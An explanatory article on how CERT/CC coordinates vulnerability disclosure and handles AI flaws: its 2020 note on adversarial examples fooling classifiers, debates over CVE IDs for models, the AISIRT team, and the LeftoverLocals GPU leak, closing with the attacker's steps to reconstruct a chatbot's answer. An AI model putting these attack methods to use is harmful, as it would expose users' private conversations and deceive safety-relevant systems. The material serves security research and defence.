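# CERT/CC and the handling of AI vulnerabilities

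## How CERT/CC coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, acts as a go-between for people who find security flaws in software and the vendors (the companies or projects that make the affected products). It takes the finder's report, alerts the vendors, gives them some weeks to prepare a fix, and then publishes an advisory. This process is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Founded in 1988, CERT/CC was the first team of its kind. Since 2020, its staff have also tried to handle flaws in machine-learning systems this way. The process works for some of those flaws but not others, mostly because of how the ordinary procedure works.

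*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The cause can be a coding defect, but also a design decision, a bad configuration, or an unexpected interaction between two systems.

### Origins, money and names

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a self-copying program began to spread from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet, according to *The Morris Worm*, a thirtieth-anniversary retrospective. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for much of the early network, had no standing team to handle such incidents. William Scherlis, then at DARPA, wrote a memo proposing one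 called the "National Computer Infection Action Team", though the name did not catch on. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that on 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon, and the two agreed to start the team there.

In its announcement that December, DARPA (1988) argued that no single organisation could keep enough in-house expertise for so many kinds of computer, so the remedy had to be "an organized community response of experts". The new centre's job was to know which experts to contact and to put them in touch with each other, and that is largely still its job.

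The SEI is a federally funded research and development center, a nonprofit partnership run by a university or company to do research for the US government. The Defense Department sponsors ten of these centers, by the SEI's count. Federal procurement rules require them to act in the public interest and avoid conflicts of interest, which helps when competing vendors have to trust one coordinator with their unrepaired flaws. In 2025 the Defense Department renewed Carnegie Mellon's contract to run the institute for another five years. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the contract was worth $1.5 billion and was awarded without competitive bidding.

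The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funds CERT/CC's vulnerability coordination. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the web platform on which CERT/CC handles its cases, and the machine-readable copies of the advisories name their issuer as CERT/CC "under DHS/CISA". The notice on CERT/CC's platform documentation (2025) shows that the department's money reaches the team through the SEI's defense contract.

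CERT/CC is easy to confuse with organizations that have similar names. It is now the part of the SEI's CERT Division that coordinates disclosure. The division is the SEI's whole cybersecurity branch, and it grew out of CERT/CC under Richard Pethia, its director from 1988 to 2016. SEI's *The CERT Division* says that by 2016 it had more than 200 people working on insider threats, digital forensics and secure coding, among other things. US-CERT was a separate government team that Homeland Security set up in 2003 with Carnegie Mellon's help. CISA retired it in February 2023 and, as MeriTalk reported, moved its alerts to the agency's own website. Many other countries have a national CERT that licenses the name from Carnegie Mellon and answers to its own government. CERT/CC also helped found the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the international association to which many such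 teams belong.

### One report, from intake to publication

One routine CERT/CC case involved Orthanc, an open-source server that clinics use to store and exchange medical scans. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at the firm Machine Spirits found several memory errors in it. The most serious could let a malformed image crash the server or, under some conditions, let an attacker run code on it. CERT/CC published its advisory, *Multiple Heap Buffer Overflows in Orthanc DICOM Server* (2026), on 9 April.

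A case starts with a report, usually submitted through a web form. CERT/CC's staff check the claims as far as they can and decide whether to take the case on. They may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or because they lack the time. According to the front page of its *Vulnerability Notes Database*, CERT/CC gives priority to flaws that affect several vendors, or that bear on safety, critical or internet infrastructure, or national security. It also favours sectors that are new to vulnerability disclosure, which could include AI. CERT/CC may also step in, according to its FAQ, when a reporter wants to stay anonymous or when a dispute between reporter and vendor needs a mediator. The Orthanc case involved only one vendor, but the server stores patients' scans, so the flaw clearly bore on safety.

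A reporter who submits the form accepts that CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its own site and when. The reporter still owns the information and may publish it elsewhere at any time. A case therefore stays secret only as long as every participant agrees to keep it secret.

Next, the staff contact the vendor through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. The vendor gets an email and finds the case on its dashboard. Participants can see who else is in the case, and they discuss it on one shared page. On the platform, they can send private messages only to CERT/CC. CERT/CC adopted this arrangement because relaying every message between a dozen vendors through a coordinator slows all of them down. In its notice of the change, CERT/CC acknowledged that it was asking vendors to share the work of learning a new system, but it expected each case to take less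 effort afterwards.

The participants then keep the vulnerability private during an embargo while the vendor prepares a patch. In its guide to coordinated disclosure, CERT/CC sets the typical embargo at 45 days and allows for negotiation. If the vendor answers, the staff help to develop and test the patch where needed, and pass it privately to "downstream" vendors, who build the faulty component into their own products. If the vendor never answers, the staff still try to warn the downstream vendors, send a last reminder and publish. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the people told in advance may include vendors whose products turn out to be safe, outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure and CERT/CC's sponsors.

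One or two weeks before the planned publication date, CERT/CC sends the vendor and the reporter a draft for comment and a CVE ID, the flaw's public identifier. The Orthanc disclosure followed this timetable. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5442* (2026) shows that CERT/CC reserved the ID for one of the overflows on 2 April and published it on 9 April, the same day as the advisory. By then, users could upgrade to version 1.12.11, which fixed all the flaws.

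CERT/CC calls its advisories vulnerability notes and gives each a number that starts with VU#. It has published more than 3,500 of them, covering over 2,300 vendors. A note describes the flaw, its impact and the remedy, then lists each vendor as affected, not affected or unknown. Vendors can add a statement, which they may use to disagree publicly. *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)*, a note from November 2026, concerns programs that compare file names byte by byte on a file system that treats different spellings as the same name. An attacker can use this mismatch to get a file past a filter. In a statement that CERT/CC published in the note, the Apache Commons project rejected the finding and said the fault was in other people's code.

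### What a CVE ID is good for

MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program and delegates the numbering of vulnerabilities to other organisations, many of them vendors. There were about 120 of these CVE Numbering Authorities in 2020. CERT/CC is one, but it prefers that vendors number flaws in their own products. It assigns a number itself when no affected vendor is an authority, when a vendor that is an authority declines or cannot act, or when several vendors are involved and nobody can determine in time who should assign it.

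The program has no strict definition of a vulnerability. Under the rules that Spring and colleagues quote, an issue must count as one if the product's owner considers it one. Otherwise, the numbering authority has discretion. It should count an issue that it finds violates the product's security policy, and it may count one that merely has some negative impact.

CVE IDs matter because network scanners and the US National Vulnerability Database depend on them. A company that wants to know whether it is exposed runs a scanner over its network. The scanner identifies, say, version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, looks it up and returns CVE-2017-9788. If a flaw has no CVE ID, the scanner has nothing to look up. The National Vulnerability Database, which a federal standards agency maintains, includes only entries that have a CVE ID. Federal rules require civilian agencies to patch all "known"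 vulnerabilities, and officials usually read "known" as "in that database". Spring and colleagues concluded in 2020 that CVE IDs drive vulnerability management more than the vulnerabilities themselves do. Within days, Spain's national cybersecurity institute had its own entry for the Orthanc CVE ID, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5442* (2026), which lists the affected versions in a form that software can match.

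A VU# number does not serve the same purpose as a CVE ID. Some CERT/CC notes cover several CVE IDs, and others cover problems outside the CVE program's scope. The macOS note has four CVE IDs and a fifth entry, for the general type of flaw, with only CERT/CC's own number.

The federal contract behind the CVE program nearly ran out in 2025. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a resulting proposal to write CISA's responsibility for the program into law. The number of new CVE IDs is also rising rapidly, and in September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the records. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that outside experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to judge any improvement.

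### SSVC: an action instead of a score

A hospital can use a CVE ID to find out that it runs a vulnerable server. The usual guide to how fast it should patch is a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. INCIBE lists the Orthanc overflow at 9.8, or "critical". But the score is the same for every organization and doesn't specify what any of them should do.

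Researchers at CERT/CC designed an alternative and named it by spelling CVSS backwards: SSVC, for Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. It is a decision tree. The user answers a few questions, each with two or three possible answers, and follows the branches to an end point that names an action. CISA's version has four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw? (no; a working demonstration is public; attacks are under way)
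- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Does success give the attacker partial or total control of the software?
- How much would an attack harm the organisation's mission and the public's well-being? (low, medium, high)

The end points are Track (patch in the normal cycle), Track* (the same, but watch closely), Attend (patch sooner than normal and tell supervisors) and Act (patch as soon as possible, with leadership involved).

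GCVE's *CVE-2026-5443* (2026) lists CISA's answers to the first three questions for a related flaw in Orthanc: no exploitation, automatable, total control. The fourth answer depends on the organization. A university lab that keeps only test images on the server would answer "low", which leads to Track. A hospital whose radiology department stops when the server stops would answer "high", which leads to Attend. If attacks began, the lab would move to Attend and the hospital to Act, though the CVSS base score would be the same in all four cases.

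Coordinators use their own decision tree to choose whether to decline a report, track it or coordinate it. Its questions include whether the report is credible, whether it is already public, and whether anyone has contacted the vendor.

### Vultron: a case as a set of states

When a vulnerability affects ten vendors, disclosure involves ten sequences of steps like the one described in the Orthanc case, all at different points. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposed a formal protocol for this, partly so that different organisations' case-tracking software could exchange cases. The name plays on Voltron, the cartoon robot that a team of defenders forms by joining together.

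Vultron gives every participant three state machines, each a list of possible states plus rules for moving between them. The first tracks whether the participant has received the report, judged it valid or invalid, accepted it for work, deferred it, or closed it. The second tracks the embargo. One participant proposes it, others accept it or ask to revise it, and it eventually expires or ends early. The third tracks the case through six yes-or-no facts: whether the vendor knows, whether a fix is ready, whether users have installed it, whether the public knows, whether exploit code is public, and whether anyone has seen attacks.

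Householder describes each case with six letters, lowercase for no and uppercase for yes: whether the vendor knows of the vulnerability (v), a fix is ready (f), users have installed it (d), the public knows of the vulnerability (p), an exploit is known (x), and an attack is known (a). Every case starts at *vfdpxa*. Six letters would allow 64 combinations, but a fix can't be ready until the vendor knows of the vulnerability, and users can't install it until it is ready. The first three letters therefore have only four possible combinations and the other three have eight, which gives 32 in total. On the day of its advisory, Orthanc was at about *VFdPxa*: the vendor and the public knew of the vulnerability and a fix was ready, but users had not yet installed it, and no exploit or attack was known.

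The separate machines matter when participants disagree. In the macOS case, Apache Commons had in effect marked the report invalid while other projects had accepted it and shipped patches, so a single status for the whole case would have been wrong for at least one participant. The notation is more complicated than the underlying question, which is who else needs to know what, and when. A case is over when nobody else needs to know anything. Vultron was at version 0.4.0 when Householder published it, and he presented it as a proposal.

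### The full-disclosure dispute and the 45 days

For most of the 1990s, CERT/CC generally did not publicize a flaw until the vendor had a fix. Many researchers objected that vendors had no financial reason to fix a flaw that outsiders did not know about. Meanwhile, they argued, attackers found and traded the same flaws, and administrators did not know to switch off the vulnerable services. These critics favored full disclosure, which meant publishing everything about a flaw, often including working exploit code, to embarrass the vendor into fixing it. Their main forum was a mailing list called Bugtraq.

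On 3 October 2000 the head of CERT/CC's vulnerability team posted *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to that list. From 9 October, CERT/CC would publish the vulnerabilities reported to it 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. It could shorten the period in response to active attacks or an especially serious threat, or lengthen it if a flaw required changes to a technical standard.

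CERT/CC accepted much of the critics' case in its new policy. CERT/CC (2000) said it would now disclose flaws that it might previously have withheld, and acknowledged that researchers often felt they had "no choice but to make the information public" to force a vendor's hand. It still would not publish exploit code because, in its experience, the few people who could make good use of an exploit were far outnumbered by those whom its malicious use would hurt. It also refused to set a deadline shorter than 45 days, which it called "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization", and said a shorter one would not speed up repairs. CERT/CC based both claims on its experience and gave no figures. Still, the critics' main complaint had been that vendors could wait forever, and a fixed deadline answers that complaint even if 45 days is somewhat arbitrary.

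The current policy keeps the 45 days and most of the old text. In the 2000 version, CERT/CC promised to disclose "all vulnerabilities" reported to it. It has since removed the word "all" and now reserves the right to decline a report or leave it unpublished. The policy counts the 45 days from the initial report, but CERT/CC's guide counts them from the first attempt to contact the vendor. The difference between the two dates should be small, because CERT/CC also promises in the policy to forward reports as soon as practical.

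Exceptions can extend the time before disclosure well beyond CERT/CC's default of 45 days. CERT/CC notified Apple of the macOS file-name problem on 20 May 2026 and was still bringing in new vendors on 26 June. It published on 16 November, 180 days after notifying Apple.

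## The 2020 note on fooling machine-learning classifiers

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published VU#425163, a vulnerability note about a method of training software rather than a particular product. It concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. The note warns that anyone who can influence a classifier's inputs can make it give a wrong answer. Allen Householder, who later designed Vultron, wrote it with Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright.

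They started from the usual formula for training. A classifier is a function *f* with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. Its input *x* is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and *y* is the correct label. A loss function *L* measures how wrong an answer is. Training means looking for the parameters that make the average loss, E, as small as possible:

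minimise over θ: E[ *L*( *f*(θ, *x*), *y* ) ]

Finding the exact minimum for a neural network usually takes too much computation, so developers settle for parameters that are good enough. Developers generally find these by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a few examples, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves each one slightly, and repeats.

An attacker can reverse this procedure to create an adversarial example, holding the parameters fixed and altering the input to make the answer worse. The note's formal claim is that, for any neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent, an attacker can find an input that differs from the original by less than "some arbitrary ε" and gets an arbitrarily different label.

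The note gives three examples. An attacker who supplies an audio clip can make speech recognition transcribe it as any text they choose. Someone wearing specially made spectacle frames can make facial recognition identify them as a chosen person. In March 2019, researchers on a closed course used stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. In January 2020, other researchers showed similar attacks using images from a projector that a drone could carry. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks of computing time.

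CERT/CC recommended using two defences together. One is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that the classifier learns to resist them. The other is defence in depth, the ordinary practice of surrounding a component with other protections in case it fails. Adversarial training makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out, and making a classifier more robust can reduce its accuracy and require much more training. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, it needed extra training on more than a billion images, and attacks of the same type still worked more than half the time.

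VU#425163 looks unusual beside the Orthanc advisory, which had a vendor, a fixed version to install and a severity score of 9.8. CERT/CC listed no vendors for VU#425163 and notified none, because the problem was generic, and it knew of no specific practical solution. The CVSS score is 0, but the fields for how an attack works and what it damages are all blank, so the 0 seems to come from an empty form rather than a judgement that the flaw is harmless. An embargo would have had no purpose, because there was nobody to warn and no patch to wait for.

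### How small a change is enough

Simple arithmetic shows that the claim about an arbitrarily small change is too strong. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A photograph scores 0.8. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, and the output changes from "cat" to "dog".

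This is why classifiers with many inputs are so easy to fool. With ten inputs instead of 1,000, the same alteration would have moved the total by only 0.01, too little to change the classification. But if the attacker may change each input by at most *d*, the total can move by at most 1,000 × 0.1 × *d*, or 100*d*. Cancelling a score of 0.8 takes a *d* of at least 0.008, so no attack limited to smaller changes can alter this photograph's classification.

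Real neural networks are more complicated, but their scores also change continuously with the input, so any input not exactly on the border between two labels has some safe margin around it. An attacker who may also choose the starting photograph can pick one right beside the border, where a tiny change is enough to change the label. This is true of any classifier that has a border, even one that never makes a mistake. Researchers have shown that the margins are often very small by human standards. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) cite image and voice recognition systems that failed after changes no human could perceive.

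The note probably also puts too much blame on gradient descent, since the arithmetic above doesn't depend on how the developer found the weights. Musser and colleagues observe that attacks on deep learning (training large, many-layered networks) are in some ways elaborations of attacks on older methods.

Neither error matters much to a defender. Spring and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the note, wrote later in 2020 that researchers favour tiny changes largely because they are easy to treat mathematically. An intruder who can write to a file can usually change as much of it as they like. The road stickers and spectacle frames worked even though they were visible. The weakness also remains, and Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, still lists attackers' ability to construct inputs that get specific results from AI systems as a basic risk.

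### What would happen if algorithms and models had CVE IDs

CERT/CC tracked the flaw only under its own VU# number. In their 2020 paper, Spring and colleagues asked what would change if it also had a CVE ID. They then asked the same about trained models, which are produced by running an algorithm on data. Their example was a T-shirt printed with a pattern, designed by other researchers, that hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, two widely used programs for detecting people in images. Spring and colleagues called the hypothetical identifier "CVE-tee" and followed both cases through the six services that make up vulnerability management.

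**Discovery** would change little, except that the security community would suddenly count a whole academic field among those who find flaws. Researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014. If CVE IDs were assigned to algorithms, two algorithms with the same type of flaw would get separate IDs, just as two web browsers do when each has a buffer overflow. If IDs were assigned to models, every machine-learning system would have an open CVE ID on release, because every known model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences.

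The severity score causes trouble at intake, where staff sort and rank reports. The authors tried scoring VU#425163. An attack can come over a network, can be automated, and needs no login or action by the user. A fooled model can affect the whole car or robot around it, and in the worst case the car crashes. Even assuming that no secrets leak, the score comes to 10.0, the maximum, for a flaw that has a 0 on CERT/CC's website. The authors thought 10.0 was unreasonable and suspected that the scoring system was at fault, since it calls for a "reasonable worst case" when an algorithm could be part of almost anything. They expected SSVC, which asks about each organisation's own circumstances, to adapt better. Most model flaws would also score above 9.0, and there would be many more of them.

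The note estimates that assigning IDs to models would add no more than several hundred IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 issued in 2019. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that every released model would qualify, so the number of additional IDs is unclear.

**Analysis** requires a security team to know whether it runs the vulnerable component. Companies already struggle to list the software libraries in their products, and they rarely list algorithms. Vendors might refuse to say which algorithms they use, claiming the choice is a trade secret. Researchers were also still studying the underlying cause of adversarial examples. A model is easier to analyze than an algorithm because it is used for a specific task. For example, a site that uses cameras to detect people could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, since a deceptive heat pattern is much harder to make than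 a deceptive printed shirt.

**Coordination** is difficult because no list exists of which products use which algorithms or models, which is also why the note listed no vendors. The researchers who found the flaw would also question why it needed an ID when they had known about it for years. If models were given CVE IDs, academics might see them as a black mark and stop sharing their work. On the other hand, the authors pointed out that medical device makers had gradually learned to work with security teams, and that OpenAI had released its GPT-2 language model in stages over six months.

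Security researchers usually give a vendor time to prepare a fix before disclosing a flaw. Machine-learning researchers are under pressure to publish quickly, so they post a paper as soon as it is ready, without warning anyone. The authors were almost certain that this difference would cause conflict, but they did not try to predict how it would end.

That leaves **response**, which means finding and fixing affected systems. A scanner can read a web server's version number, but it can't easily detect how a model inside a closed product was trained. Staff would have to annotate their inventories by hand, and once they had found the vulnerable systems they would have no patch to install. They could still add protections, or decide that a system was not worth its risk. According to the note, the most realistic benefit was that owners would discover they had taken on more vulnerable systems than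 they realised.

Spring and colleagues also checked whether the CVE program's rules would allow CERT/CC to assign an ID to VU#425163 and, read literally, the rules supported assigning one. No company or standards body owns gradient descent, so there was no vendor to ask whether the flaw counted. They argued that a system's accepted error rate could serve as its security policy, which an attacker would violate by feeding it inputs that would otherwise be rare. MD5, a cryptographic algorithm, already had a CVE ID, which set a precedent. Under the rules, flaws share a single ID when nobody can use the affected functionality securely, and nobody knew a secure way to train with gradient descent.

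Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts still disliked the idea. The algorithm had no owner, some models never receive input from an attacker, and many organisations require staff to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, which in this case they could not do. They preferred an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of general types of mistake, which already had one, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. The paper ends without a recommendation.

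One real case went more smoothly, a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone when it recognises the owner's face. Apple fixed the flaw, numbered CVE-2019-8760, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but gave no details. The ordinary process worked because Apple owned the model, could retrain it and could send the result to its customers. This suggests that the main obstacle for VU#425163 was the lack of an owner and a fix, rather than the use of machine learning.

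Several other catalogues record what a CVE ID leaves out. MITRE's ATLAS covers the techniques attackers use against AI systems in general, and MITRE also publishes case studies. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, includes ethical failures and harmful uses of AI as well as security flaws. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) counted 53 entries in AVID and 31 MITRE case studies up to June 2025. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks broad categories of risk for web developers, and only one category in the top ten that Spring and colleagues examined overlapped with CVE IDs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, though Spring and colleagues criticised an early draft for ignoring failures that arise in deployment. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026), by the industry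 coalition CoSAI, found significant gaps in the NIST, MITRE and OWASP frameworks and said organisations' most pressing problem was putting them into practice.

### Whether model flaws differ in kind

Spring later moved to CISA, the agency that sponsors CERT/CC's case platform, and continued to argue that existing security practice should cover AI. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring wrote that AI is a type of software and that its developers must adopt CVE IDs. An attacker can make a model give a wrong answer by crafting an adversarial example, but can also break into the server and change the answer there, using methods criminals already know well. Protecting the model therefore matters most once the ordinary software around it is secure. Lai and Spring conceded that adversarial inputs are "practically different" from the usual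 failures to check input, even if the concept is similar.

In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa challenged the argument that AI is too unpredictable for established methods with examples from conventional software. In 1986 a timing error in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Such errors are hard to reproduce, and engineers often cannot trace them to a single line of code. In 2021 a flaw in the web server NGINX could let an attacker take total control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes of input. These examples are good answers to the claim that only AI behaves erratically, but they concern testing, and a team can test a system thoroughly without knowing how to repair it.

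*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), an SEI paper co-written by VanHoudnos, gives a better reply on repair. It accepts that many AI flaws have no known fix, and points out that ordinary computing has such flaws too. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In such cases the industry blocks specific known attacks, makes others harder to carry out, and adds layers of defence.

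Their paper is about red-teaming, in which a team plays the attacker to find weaknesses. It draws on an SEI review of 99 papers on red-teaming AI and 69 on red-teaming conventional systems. None of the 69 recorded a team attacking an AI component. The AI papers skipped steps that conventional teams treat as standard, such as agreeing the rules with the host beforehand. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had already warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater". Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) reported that hackers at the Def Con conference called red-teaming "BS".

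Sinha and colleagues describe a method of extracting training data from a language model. The researchers who discovered it told OpenAI, which patched its model, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. Their example is a fair argument for having something like CERT/CC even when a flaw has no complete fix.

Lohn and Hoffman argued that model flaws differ in kind from ordinary software flaws, and that the lack of a patch is only one reason. Vendors may know about a flaw and reasonably leave it alone. OpenAI once noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 and decided it did not justify the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining. Defending against one attack can also make another easier. For example, a classifier that resists attempts to hide a tank in an image may become more likely to see tanks that aren't there.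 Many systems also adapt to their users, so a trick that unlocks one person's phone may fail on another's. Lohn and Hoffman concluded that responsibility would shift from vendors to users, so disclosures should inform users directly. They also wanted disclosures to include working attack code more often. CERT/CC had refused to publish such code in 2000, but they argued that attacks on machine learning were too unreliable to be much use to criminals, while defenders needed the code to test their own versions of a model.

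Their claim about unreliable attacks, made in 2022, has probably held up least well. Later evidence supports their claim about patching. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 RAND study by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, examined the components of generative AI systems, from training data to user interface, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. Alhajjar and colleagues found that most differ fundamentally from conventional software flaws because they arise from data and statistical learning rather than coding mistakes. Many can be only partly patched. They judged that the greatest overall risk lies in training data, where an attacker's additions can persist through later versions of a model. They still recommended clear criteria for fitting AI flaws into existing vulnerability management, so even fundamental differences need not lead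 to a separate system.

Bieringer and colleagues reject adaptation, which they call "doomed to fail". They argue that virtually every model is open to attack, so defenders learn almost nothing from another report that a particular model is vulnerable. Defenders need to know which attacks people are actually using. An attack may also be a single query, and there can be hundreds of ways to compute one, so attacks could overwhelm a procedure that handles each case carefully. They propose that companies pool harmful inputs and release them in batches, with an independent body to oversee reporting.

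A July 2022 workshop held by CSET and Stanford University, which Spring helped organise, reached a middle position. In their report on it, Musser and colleagues recommend that researchers and security staff experiment with extending existing processes, but warn that people often disagree about what counts as an AI vulnerability. For example, sunglasses make facial recognition less reliable, but wearing them is hardly an attack. CERT/CC's definition depends on a security policy, but most models have no written policy that would settle such cases. This is one reason *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended scope.

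Sinha and colleagues propose a practical distinction, close to what CERT/CC's analysts had wanted in 2020. They would treat an unpatchable weakness as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific implementation of an attack as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE ID. VU#425163 would then be a class and CVE-tee an instance of it. A vendor could receive a report about the T-shirt and retrain its detector to recognise people wearing that pattern. Bieringer and colleagues' objection would still apply, since an attacker could print a shirt with a different pattern.

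## The AI incident response team and the GPU memory leak

Three years after the note on classifiers, the SEI set up the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) dates the plan to the summer of 2023. The team was partly operational in August and fully in October, and the university announced it in November.

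Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes the team's two main tasks as responding to threats and security incidents that involve AI, and leading research on how to handle such incidents and reduce the vulnerabilities behind them. The SEI runs the team and draws on cybersecurity and machine-learning specialists from across the university. The university described a wide remit, from consumer platforms to critical infrastructure. At the RSA security conference in 2024, the team's leaders described a narrower focus on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use or are interested in. This focus may reflect the team's funding, as Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* reports that it works with sponsors in the Defense and Homeland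 Security departments.

Lauren McIlvenny, the SEI's technical director of threat analysis, was leading AISIRT in 2026, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Gregory Touhill, director of the CERT Division when the team started, explained its work in interviews and spoke alongside McIlvenny at RSA. They had modelled the team on an ordinary incident response team, with system administrators, network engineers and threat researchers, and added machine-learning practitioners. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the structure to change.

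AISIRT takes reports through the same web form as CERT/CC, so an outsider can't easily tell which AI cases belong to which team. Touhill told Federal News Network that CERT/CC had received "numerous" reports of AI incidents and that all of them were then under embargo. He gave no figure, and the university gave none in either of its announcements. Some reports concerned tampering with the data supplied to AI systems, attacks on algorithms, or defects in hardware and software. Others described people scanning AI systems to identify their models and frameworks.

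### "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities"

Infosecurity Magazine reported this as the first lesson McIlvenny and Touhill presented at RSA. They considered existing security processes mature enough to extend to AI, but said that tools for finding AI flaws "aren't there yet". Their claim is partly true by definition, because McIlvenny's use of "vulnerability" already covered most of the difficult cases. It included conventional software bugs, weaknesses to adversarial examples, and flaws that allow combined attacks.

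Touhill thought AI systems were harder to investigate. They often run across several cloud providers and contain code in several programming languages, so staff struggle to tell an attack from a defect. He also said that a generative model changes as it learns, so investigators can never quite reproduce the moment when something went wrong. That seems too strong when the developer keeps a copy of each version, but outside researchers usually don't have those copies.

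CERT/CC had seen similar problems with internet-connected devices, which its staff studied in 2014 and 2015, drawing up a list of the difficulties in analysing their flaws. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* says many of these difficulties also apply to AI systems. Touhill called some of the reports his staff received "self-inflicted wounds", the result of developers skipping ordinary software engineering in a race to market.

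### How leftover data reveals a chatbot's answer

On 8 September 2023, while AISIRT was still getting started, the security firm Trail of Bits told CERT/CC about a flaw in some graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation for AI. Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the firm, had found that a program running on one of the affected GPUs could read data that another program had left behind. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes the flaw and an attack that uses it to read another person's conversation with a chatbot. CERT/CC lists the flaw as VU#446598, and its CVE ID is CVE-2023-4969.

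A GPU contains many compute units that work in parallel. Each has a small, very fast store called local memory, where programs keep numbers they need repeatedly. A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. An application launches many short kernels in a row, and the GPU generally finishes one before starting the next, even when the next belongs to a different user. On the vulnerable chips, local memory was not reliably cleared between kernels.

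Sorensen tested for this with two programs. The "writer" filled local memory with a known value, such as 123. The "listener", which could belong to another user or app, copied out whatever was in local memory without first storing anything there. If the copy contained 123s, the GPU was leaking. A listener needs fewer than ten lines of code and usually no special privileges. Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and saw the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm.

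The amount of data leaked depends on the size of the chip. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, or about 5.5 megabytes (MB) in total, and a listener can read all of it each time it runs. The researchers used the open-source program llama.cpp to run a language model with seven billion parameters on this card. The GPU processes the model's roughly 33 layers in turn, and 33 × 5.5 gives roughly the 181 MB that Trail of Bits reports for each query. A language model goes through its layers again for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a long answer probably exposes more, though much of the data would be repeated.

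Even 181 MB is only a fraction of what the model computes with, because a single layer can involve hundreds of megabytes. The attacker therefore has to get the rest elsewhere, in two steps:

1. **Identify the model.** About 80 MB of the stolen data consists of the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. If the victim is using a model whose weights are public, the attacker can recognise it from this sample and download the whole thing.
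2. **Steal the input to the last layer.** The last layer multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of weights to get a score for each possible next token. The table takes up about 128 MB, too much to steal, but the attacker already has it from the download. The list takes up only about 4 kilobytes and fits in local memory, so the attacker can copy all of it and repeat the multiplication.

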